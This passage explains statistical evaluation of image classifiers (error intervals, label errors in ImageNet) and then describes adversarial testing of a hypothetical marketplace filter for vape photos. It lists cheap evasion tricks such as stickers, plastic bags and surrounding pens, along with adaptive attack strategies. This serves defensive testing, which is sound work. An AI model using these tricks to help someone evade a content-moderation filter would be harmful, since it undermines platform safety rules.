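For three errors in 60 images, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate is 1.7% to 13.7%. For two errors on the five snowy signs in the random set, it is 12% to 77%, so those five images provide very little information about the error rate on snowy signs. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 95% Wilson intervals usually contained the true rate between 92.5% and 97.5% of the time, while the simple interval consistently contained it less than 95% of the time.

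### When a test finds no errors

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random images produce no errors is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. No errors in 3,000 random images puts the error rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, and no errors in 300 only puts it below 1%. The rule also works in reverse. The classifier fails on a snowy sign in one image in 20,000, so a tester needs about 60,000 random images for a 95% chance of seeing this failure even once.

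The bound holds only for images from the same source as the test images. A random set of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including a snow-covered sign, so a classifier that fails on every such sign could easily make no errors on the test. The bound on its average error rate would still be correct. To bound the error rate on snow-covered signs, n must count only those signs. Drug-safety researchers apply the rule to age and sex subgroups in the same way, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule also doesn't cover an attacker, who can keep trying images until one fools the classifier.

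### From group results to an overall rate

Results on targeted sets can be combined into an overall error rate if the tester knows how common each group is. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the corresponding formula for accuracy. If group k makes up a share $W_k$ of the images in use, and the classifier's error rate on $n_k$ random images from that group is $e_k$, then

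$$e = \sum_k W_k e_k, \qquad \text{Var}(e) \approx \sum_k W_k^2\,\frac{e_k(1-e_k)}{n_k}$$

Take a roadside camera with 300 test images for each of three conditions:

| Condition | Share of images in use | Error rate | Contribution to overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 80% | 4% | 3.2 points |
| Night | 19% | 12% | 2.3 points |
| Fog | 1% | 50% | 0.5 points |

The overall error rate is 6.0%, give or take 1.9 points. Pooling the 900 images without weighting them would give 22%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the daylight images, so adding more of them would improve the overall estimate most. Adding foggy images would improve only the estimate for fog.

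The tester can't calculate the overall error rate without knowing how common fog is. If fog's share could be anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, the overall error rate could be anything from 5.6% to 10.0%, and labelling more foggy images wouldn't narrow that range. The tester has to measure the share from a random sample, which is easy for fog but not for a condition found in one image in 10,000. Estimating that frequency to within about 20% would take around a million images. Until the share is measured, the tester can report the error rate for each condition but not an overall rate.

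The groups can be bands of classifier confidence instead of meaningful categories. A developer can divide a large unlabelled pool into these bands, label a random sample from each, and weight the results by the size of the bands. This avoids the bias that comes from labelling only the images the classifier is least confident about. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which proposes the method for harmful comments, notes that a poor sorting model makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it. For image classifiers, *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) reports a tenfold gain in precision on CIFAR-10 from methods of this kind, but only modest gains on a set of car photographs.

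### Comparing two models on the same images

Two models tend to find the same images easy. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average. If their mistakes were unrelated, the figure would be 62%. Images on which both are right or both are wrong say nothing about which model is better, so a paired comparison uses only the rest. Let b be the number of images that only the first model gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and McNemar's test, in its simplest form, compares it with chance by computing

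$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

By convention, a z beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as more than chance.

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) includes a comparison of two models, Greedy Soups and ViT-3B, on 20,000 ImageNet images, about a fifth of which have more than one accepted label. Greedy Soups was right on 209 images that ViT-3B got wrong, and wrong on 170 that ViT-3B got right. The difference of 39 images, or 0.2 percentage points, gives a z-score of 2.0. Treating the two models' scores as coming from separate sets of images would give a z-score of only about 1.5.

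Pairing saves more test images when the models make many of the same mistakes. For two models with 76% accuracy that differ on 15% of images, an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference takes about 11,800 shared images, compared with about 29,000 per model if the test sets are separate. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that users of common sample-size calculators can easily get half the number they need if they apply the pairing adjustment to a figure that accounts for only one model's variance.

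A tester can also compare the classifier's answers on the clean and altered versions of each image. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates harmful flips, where a right answer becomes wrong, from corrections, where a wrong answer becomes right. If 8% of images show harmful flips and 3% show corrections, accuracy falls by only five points, so the change in accuracy alone understates how many answers the alteration broke.

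### Measuring a group on the images that revealed it

A search for failing groups tends to pick groups whose error rates are high in the sample by chance. If the earlier classifier, which gets 10% of images wrong at random, is tested on 1,000 images sorted into 50 groups of 20, the worst-looking group will have an error rate of about 27% on average, but its expected error rate on new images is still 10%. The binomial interval doesn't account for this, because it is valid only if the tester chose the group before seeing the results.

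Real weaknesses look worse than they are for the same reason. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) simulated medical trials in which a treatment harmed one subgroup of patients. Three methods of finding the subgroup overstated the harm, measured as a hazard ratio, by 57% to 63% when they estimated it from the same data they had searched. Estimates for the true subgroup were 5% to 13% too high.

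*SubROC* (2025) avoids this bias by searching one part of the data and measuring on the other. It also compares each group with 1,000 random sets of the same size and class balance, and corrects for the number of groups tested. Even when a group is measured on new images, its description can be wrong. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites a finding by Johnson and colleagues that models often do badly on the images a search returns but not on the full set of images that fit the description. A tester who reports a weakness on "birds in flight" therefore needs new pictures of birds in flight, chosen without regard to the model's answers.

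### Wrong labels in ImageNet

These intervals don't account for wrong labels, and a larger test set doesn't reduce that problem. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a trained network to flag 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation labels as doubtful, then showed each flagged image to five crowd workers. For 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the validation set, fewer than three workers agreed with the official label. Nobody checked the labels that the network hadn't flagged, so the true figure could be higher.

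Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had trained annotators relabel every validation image, with suggestions from several models. They put the share of wrong labels at about 12%. This includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing on ImageNet's list. A third of all images show objects from more than one class. The new labels, called ReImageNet, affect some models much more than others:

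| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (multimodal) | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL (multimodal) | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| EVA-02 (fine-tuned on ImageNet) | 91.3% | 91.4% |

Part of each gain comes from more lenient scoring, which now accepts any object in the picture as a correct answer. That doesn't explain why EVA-02 gained almost nothing. It probably learned some of ImageNet's labelling errors in training, so it lost credit for repeating them about as often as it gained credit elsewhere. Northcutt and colleagues similarly found in 2021 that larger networks reproduced wrong labels more often than smaller ones. Wrong test labels can therefore favour models trained on data with the same errors, including when ImageNet classifiers are compared with CLIP.

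### Apparent failures near the top of a benchmark

The more accurate a model is, the larger the share of its apparent errors that come from the labels. A panel of five reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes by ViT-3B, which had scored 96.3%, and found that 298 (44%) were correct or unclear answers, or had a faulty label. This review raised the model's measured accuracy to 97.9%. A person who knew the classes would still find about 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes obviously wrong.

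Vasudevan and colleagues then counted 341 errors for Greedy Soups with the updated labels, 37 fewer than for ViT-3B. This comparison unfairly favored ViT-3B, because the panel had reviewed only that model's mistakes and had not yet seen 198 of Greedy Soups' wrong answers. On review, 92 of those 198 turned out to be correct or to involve a problematic label. That left Greedy Soups with 249 errors, 129 fewer than ViT-3B.

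Another drawback of reviewing only mistakes is that it can only raise a score. If a model's prediction matches a wrong label, the image counts as a success and nobody reviews it. Reviewing a random sample of the successes as well would be fairer.

Small test sets have the advantage that people can check every label. Vasudevan and colleagues built ImageNet-M from 68 images that classifiers had got obviously wrong, and checked the labels carefully. The best model that had played no part in choosing the images got 42 right, or 62%, with a Wilson interval from 50% to 72%. The set is too small to separate similar models, but it does show that obvious errors remained.

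### Wrong labels in filtered sets

Adversarial filtering selects mislabelled images along with images that classifiers really get wrong. About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet's validation set, which an earlier project called ReaL had relabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) looked up those images and found that ReaL's raters had accepted none of the proposed classes for 39% of them, compared with 6% of the whole validation set. Some of the 39% may be hard to identify rather than mislabelled, but the figure suggests that much of the apparent failure on ImageNet-Hard has little to do with robustness. Taesiri and colleagues had earlier estimated that 14.7% of ImageNet-Hard's labels were wrong.

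ImageNet-A seems cleaner, though estimates vary. In a sample of 600 images, two judges agreed that 4.0% had wrong labels, and at least one of them objected to 15.8%. Volkov and colleagues instead took images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer, and measured how often that answer differed from the official label. It differed for 14.8% of such images in ImageNet-A, compared with 2.6% in ImageNet with corrected labels and the same classes. They attribute the excess to label errors, which gives at least 433 wrong labels among 7,500 images, or 5.8%.

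The "lower bound" assumes that the two models are as reliable on ImageNet-A as on ordinary photographs. That is doubtful for pictures selected because classifiers get them wrong, so the bound could be too high. A label error rate of about 5% hardly matters for a ResNet-50 with 2% accuracy, but it could account for half the apparent mistakes of a model with 90% accuracy.

### Fi-ImageNet-1k and the cleaned test sets

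The clearest comparison of cleaned and uncleaned test sets comes from the related field of detecting unknown objects, so its figures don't measure errors in classification accuracy. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) started with 2,597 validation images to which ReImageNet had assigned no class. Annotators compared each image with similar classes and searched the web for its source. They confirmed that 655 showed an identifiable object outside ImageNet's list, and these became the new test set. Another 962 did show an ImageNet class, which suggests that even careful relabelling needs a second check. The rest remained ambiguous.

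In these tests, a detector's threshold lets 95% of ordinary ImageNet images pass as known, and its miss rate is the share of unknown objects that also pass. If an "unknown" picture contains an ImageNet object, a detector that correctly accepts it gets a worse score. The 2023 paper *In or Out?* had checked samples of 400 images from each of eleven popular test sets and removed those that showed ImageNet objects. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared the full sets with these cleaned samples, using EVA-02 and the best of 21 detectors each time:

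| Test set | Miss rate, full set | Miss rate, cleaned sample | Images in cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 0.5% | 383 |
| Textures | 21.2% | 9.7% | 288 |
| SSB easy | 30.0% | 7.3% | 151 |
| Species | 40.2% | 15.1% | 172 |
| Average of all eleven | 22.6% | 12.2% | |

On average, almost half of the apparent failure disappeared. The cleaned samples are small, and the Wilson interval for SSB easy runs from about 4% to 13%. Choosing the best of 21 detectors on the same images used to measure its miss rate also makes that rate look too low, especially in a small sample. Neither effect is large enough to explain drops of more than 20 points.

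On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the same model had a miss rate of 65.0%. With 655 images, chance could shift that rate by less than four points either way, but the rate on the hardest of the other sets was nearly 17 points lower. Rozumnyi and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the other sets, and the average miss rate stayed within 0.13 points of the full set's, so the small size of Fi-ImageNet-1k doesn't explain its difficulty. It is harder because all of its images are ones that ImageNet's original labelling process had put in the wrong class. The 65% is therefore a miss rate for unusually confusing objects, and the rate for unknown objects in general is probably much lower.

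## Choosing test data when an adversary may choose the input

An error rate from a random sample describes images that were not chosen to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti write in *Multi-SpacePhish* (2024) that "A cat will not try to fool an ML model", but an attacker will look for images that the classifier gets wrong.

Take an online marketplace that bans the sale of vapes and uses an image classifier to screen every photograph that sellers upload. Suppose this filter misses 0.1% of ordinary photographs of vapes. That is good enough for sellers who don't know the rule, since it blocks 999 of every 1,000 of their photographs. But a seller who is trying to break the rule can keep uploading photographs until one passes. If each has a chance p of passing, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

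$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of fooling the classifier, an adversary who makes n = 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts have to be independent for this figure to hold. Uploading one photograph 1,000 times gives the same answer every time, and 1,000 photographs of one vape on one table, taken from different angles, would tend to pass or fail together.

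*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "test set attack" for submitting ordinary images in the hope that the classifier gets one wrong, which takes no technical skill. The paper includes examples of people fooling Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects hot dogs, with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

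An attacker who knows a condition that makes the classifier fail needs far fewer attempts. Suppose the filter misses half of all photographs in which a vape lies among pens. If the marketplace closes an account after three blocked uploads, a seller with ordinary photographs has a 0.3% chance of success per account, while one who knows about the pens has an 88% chance. Few ordinary sellers photograph vapes among pens, so the weakness hardly affects the average miss rate of 0.1%. We would therefore learn almost nothing about the informed seller's chances from a random test that bounds this average by the rule of three.

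Making failures rarer may not be enough to stop an attacker either. Gilmer and colleagues cite an artificial dataset on which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the model's error rate on random inputs was below one in 100 million. A tester therefore has to choose test data based on what an attacker could do rather than on which inputs are common.

### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows, can change and can afford. Testers need one because no classifier can withstand an attacker with unlimited freedom, and because an attack that is cheap in one setting may be impossible in another. For the marketplace, it might read as follows:

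- The seller wants a photograph that passes the filter and still shows buyers that a vape is for sale.
- The seller learns whether each upload passed, but can't inspect the network.
- The seller takes the photograph, so anything in it can change.
- The seller can spend an hour and open a few accounts.

Most research on adversarial examples assumes that the attacker receives a random image, rather than choosing one, and may change its colour values only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker may submit, and looked for a real system to match each kind.

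| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image, with changes nobody can see | No compelling example found |
| A given image or video, with visible changes that preserve its content | A pirated boxing match that viewers can still enjoy |
| Anything that looks normal to onlookers | A disguise that gets a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement |
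| Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone protected by face recognition |

The vape seller belongs in the fourth row. The seller can use any photograph in which buyers can recognise the product, even an ugly one. Test images made by slightly changing the pixels of existing photographs would cover only a tiny part of the images this seller could use.

The threat model should also state what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, from black-box attackers, who may only be able to submit inputs and see the results. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its parameters. The guide calls black-box attacks the most practical and reports that recent methods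 typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. If the marketplace allows three blocked uploads per account, 1,000 blocked queries would use up more than 300 accounts, so the threat model should include the account limit too.

### Cheap changes and a test set for each

The next step is to list the changes an attacker can make quickly and easily, since few people will attempt a difficult attack when an easy one works. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a stop sign. Researchers had designed stickers that made classifiers misread such signs, but someone who wants to cause a crash could knock the sign over or put a bag on it. These simpler attacks require no knowledge of machine learning and work from every angle.

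Moderators who have removed vape listings are a better source for this list of changes than machine-learning papers. They might suggest an odd camera angle, a sticker over part of the vape, a pile of pens around it or a clear plastic bag. The tester then collects about 300 photographs for each change, which is enough to estimate any miss rate to within about six percentage points. If all the changes were mixed in a single set, the average miss rate could hide a serious weakness to one of them.

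Each set should use many different vapes, rooms and cameras, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual object. It also helps to photograph each vape with and without the change. If the filter catches a vape on a bare table but misses it among pens, the pens are the likely cause. The tester should repeat the changes with permitted products that look similar, such as lipsticks and USB sticks. These photographs are needed to detect wrongful blocking, because a filter that blocked every upload would never miss a vape.

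### Attacks on the filter as deployed

A fixed set of photographs doesn't test the filter against sellers who adapt to what it blocks. Some testing should therefore use adaptive attacks, in which testers see what the filter blocks and adjust their next attempt. They should attack a copy of the whole system, including its image resizing, checks on the listing's text, account limits and human reviewers.

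Testing the network alone can make the system look worse or better than it is. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detector, whose several layers combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. An attack has to get past every layer. But if a marketplace's software shrinks each photograph before classifying it, the network may fail to recognise a small vape that it identified easily in the original.

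One group of testers should have only what a seller has. They should report the time they spent as well as the number of uploads. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. An attacker in a hurry might prefer the third-placed team's method.

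Another group should have full access to the network and use gradients to search for damaging changes that a seller could make, such as to the pattern and position of a sticker. This search can quickly find errors that many sellers might eventually reach by trial and error, even though no seller is likely to run it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes a similar connection by modeling an attacker without gradients with much the same search, except that it picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best.

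Comparing the two results also helps check them. If the group with less access does better, the gradient search was probably too weak. Gilmer and colleagues call this warning sign "hardness inversion".

### Attack types that developers don't see

Developers will use the test results to improve the filter, and after a few rounds it may handle the listed changes well without handling anything else better. To detect this, the tester should withhold some types of attack from the developers entirely. Withholding individual photographs isn't enough, because a filter trained on 1,000 pictures of vapes among pens will probably do well on another 300 of the same kind.

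Gilmer and colleagues showed that a defence against one kind of change can give little protection against others. They tested the strongest known defence for handwritten digits at the time, a network trained to resist limited changes to every pixel. When they drew a line across each digit at a random angle and position, it took a median of six attempts to cause an error. When they let an attack change the background freely but not the digit, the network got every image wrong. People could still read the digits in both cases.

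That test used tiny images and a 2018 network. Newer models trained at much larger scale resist some attacks they weren't trained on, but developers can't assume that theirs will. Gilmer and colleagues recommend holding out whole families of image changes from training, but warn that this is unlikely to be enough against an intelligent attacker.

In the vape example, the tester could share the angle, sticker and pen attacks with developers and reserve the plastic bag attack. Developers would learn the miss rate for the reserved attack but wouldn't see its photographs. Once they start working on that weakness, the attack is no longer a surprise, and the tester needs to reserve another.

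### Checking that the product is still clear

Some changes get a photograph past the filter only because they hide the vape from everyone, including buyers, and those photographs shouldn't count as failures. No formula can identify them, so people have to look. The tester could show each photograph to five people who haven't been told about vapes, ask them what is for sale, and keep the photograph in the test if at least four answer correctly.

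Checking that the product is still recognizable matters most for photographs produced by an automatic search, such as the altered images that Bartoldson and colleagues found to be invalid. It also helps to report how many photographs were rejected, because a change that usually hides the product is of little use to a seller.

Buyers on the marketplace may also know what to look for. A regular customer might recognise a vape from its charging cable, or from a picture of a particular fruit. Identifying the cable calls for reviewers who know the product. The fruit picture doesn't show a vape, so no image classifier should be expected to find one, and the marketplace would have to rely on the listing's text, the seller's history or reports from users.

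### The worst result beside the average

The table shows invented results for the vape filter. The last column assumes three independent uploads, one after another.

| Test set | Clear photographs | Missed | Miss rate | Chance of getting one past in three uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Odd angle | 300 | 9 | 3% | 9% |
| Sticker over part of the vape | 280 | 42 | 15% | 39% |
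| Clear plastic bag (reserved) | 260 | 65 | 25% | 58% |
| Among pens | 290 | 145 | 50% | 88% |

The marketplace needs both the first row and the last. The first estimates how many vapes get through when sellers aren't trying to evade the filter, and the last shows how many can get through once a seller has found the filter's worst known weakness. Pooling all 4,130 photographs would give a miss rate of 6.4%, which describes neither situation. The Stanford HAI article gives similar advice about benchmarks for shortcuts, where an average over several datasets can hide important differences between them.

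The tester should measure the worst error rate again on new photographs, as with any group singled out for its errors. Remeasuring would probably change little here, because the 95% Wilson interval for the pens is 44% to 56%, far above the next-highest rate.

### Private and renewed test sets

Publishing the photographs would let outsiders check them, but it would also show sellers what fools the classifier. The files could also end up in a later model's training data. The marketplace can publish its methods, its miss rates and a few examples while keeping most of the photographs private. An outside auditor can check the private photographs for wrong labels and unfair selection, which nobody else will be able to notice.

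Even a private set goes out of date, because sellers change their methods and developers learn from every score. Gilmer and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. They also note that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker moves first. If sellers use a trick that doesn't depend on the details of the filter, developers can collect examples and train on them, but if sellers adapt to an existing filter, developers have to anticipate the trick. On a marketplace the two sides take turns, so developers benefit from responding quickly.

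The marketplace could add new attacks to the test set every few months, using recently removed listings and a random sample of uploads that passed the filter. It needs the random sample because user reports cover only the vapes that somebody noticed. The tester shouldn't add only photographs that the current filter missed, since that filter would then be the proxy model and would be certain to score worse than a rival. It is better to identify the new trick and then collect fresh examples of it without looking at the filter's answers. Keeping part of the old set unchanged lets the marketplace compare results over time.

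### Whether worst-case tests reject useful systems

A filter that misses half of the vapes among pens may still be worth using, because it blocks nearly all careless sellers and makes the others spend time looking for a way around it. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that weak classifiers on social media can be useful when users can report what gets through. A bad worst-case result is a reason to look for a fix or add another defence, but only sometimes a reason to reject the filter.

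The choice is harder when a more robust filter is less accurate on ordinary photographs. Suppose it loses c percentage points on those and gains g points on photographs from sellers who are trying to evade it. If such sellers account for a share q of the vape photographs, the robust filter catches more vapes overall when

$$q > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

With a loss of 2 points and a gain of 30, the threshold is 2/32, or about 6%. In an example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce from Kannan and colleagues, one defended model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another withstood attacks better than the undefended model but was never the best choice.

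This calculation treats q as fixed and all missed vapes as equally harmful. But q may rise once sellers hear that a trick works, and one professional seller could do more harm than a hundred careless ones. A complete comparison would also include the harm of blocking permitted products.

Gilmer and colleagues argue that a defence which raises the ordinary error rate should be assumed to make a system less secure, because it gives attackers more errors to find. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow dissents in the same paper, arguing that the number of errors matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The vape example supports him, since the pens hardly affect the ordinary error rate but give a seller a reliable method. The paper's general argument still holds for sellers who try one ordinary photograph after another.

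### What real attackers do

Another objection is that researchers spend their time on attacks that nobody uses. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then obtained data from a company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, its detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages (Vassilev and colleagues give the figure as 4,600). Most were unlike anything in the detector's training set. The researchers examined 100 evasive pages from the rest and found simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

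The evidence from identity checks is similar. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face-recognition service used by US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of someone else. If a service let through 0.1% of 80,000 attempts, 80 would succeed. According to US prosecutors, a man later used wigs to get fake driving licences verified in a $2.5 million fraud.

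These cases are a good reason to test simple tricks first, but they don't show that optimised attacks never happen. The phishing pages were drawn from those the detector was uncertain about, so the sample would have missed any page optimised well enough to make the detector confidently wrong. An incident database also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the claim in their title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for network intrusion, where attackers can't normally see a deployed model's gradients, but it relies on an earlier observation by Apruzzese and colleagues rather than new data.

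A marketplace can consider how much effort each attack takes when it divides its testing budget. It might spend most of the money testing tricks that take a seller five minutes, and less on gradient searches. The operators of a system that guards something more valuable, such as a border crossing, would need to spend more on testing attacks that require skill and patience.

### Certified robustness

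Even a long and well-chosen list of attacks can't prove that a classifier is safe. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* concludes that a defence has to withstand both existing attacks and future ones, which nobody can run yet. Certified robustness methods prove that no change to an image within a stated limit will alter the classifier's prediction, instead of searching for a change that does.

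Randomised smoothing is the certification method that works best on large networks. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise for each colour value, and p the share of all possible noisy copies that get this answer. If p is above one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

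can alter the result. Slightly shifting the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it, so most of them keep the same answer. The system has to estimate p from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than complete certainty.

For the vape filter, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 would give R = 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a standard image, alters each value by less than one step on the 0–255 scale. If the seller put a sticker over 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the picture, and it changed each colour value there by 0.5, the change would have a length of 27.7, about 24 times the certified limit. The certificate therefore does not guarantee that the filter would still recognise the vape, let alone that it could do so among pens.

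A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so if the filter has mistaken a vape for a pen, randomised smoothing can certify that mistake. Vassilev and colleagues add that the method typically certifies only some of the test images and lowers accuracy. They also describe formal verification, which mathematically checks a network's output for every input in a given region. It avoids the uncertainty of sampling but takes a lot of computation, doesn't scale well and supports only some of the operations that networks use.

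Certificates are most useful when the real threat closely matches the mathematical limit they assume. For the marketplace, certificates could supplement the tests of small pixel changes but not replace the photographs of stickers, bags and pens.

### NIST guidance and the EU AI Act

The NIST guide is voluntary. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and calls for testing defences against strong adaptive attacks. It sets no pass mark and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on how the classifier is used. A marketplace that followed the steps above would do most of what the guide recommends for this kind of attack.

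Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lives. Providers must state a system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", tampering with training data or pre-trained components, and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no minimum score and prescribes no particular tests, but the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

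These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies that follow the official standards will be presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, was out.

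The most relevant document for testers is CEN and CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *Artificial intelligence* (May 2026). It has clauses on choosing relevant attacks, designing tests, stating what the attacker knows and setting acceptance criteria. It also includes a caveat that its measures can't guarantee protection against every attack. Work on a separate standard for robustness began only on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body.

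The draft defines an adversarial example more narrowly than the Act does, as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input". Article 15 covers any input designed to cause a mistake. A photograph of a vape among pens fits the Act's wording but arguably not the draft's. A company that tested only small changes could therefore miss the tricks that attackers are most likely to use. The definition may also remain in the first published version, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) allow AI standards to skip the final vote after a positive consultation and hold comments over for the next edition.

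A marketplace's vape filter is probably not high-risk under the Act, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to it. The draft standard is also open to systems that aren't high-risk, so the marketplace could use it voluntarily, with a broader definition of an attack.
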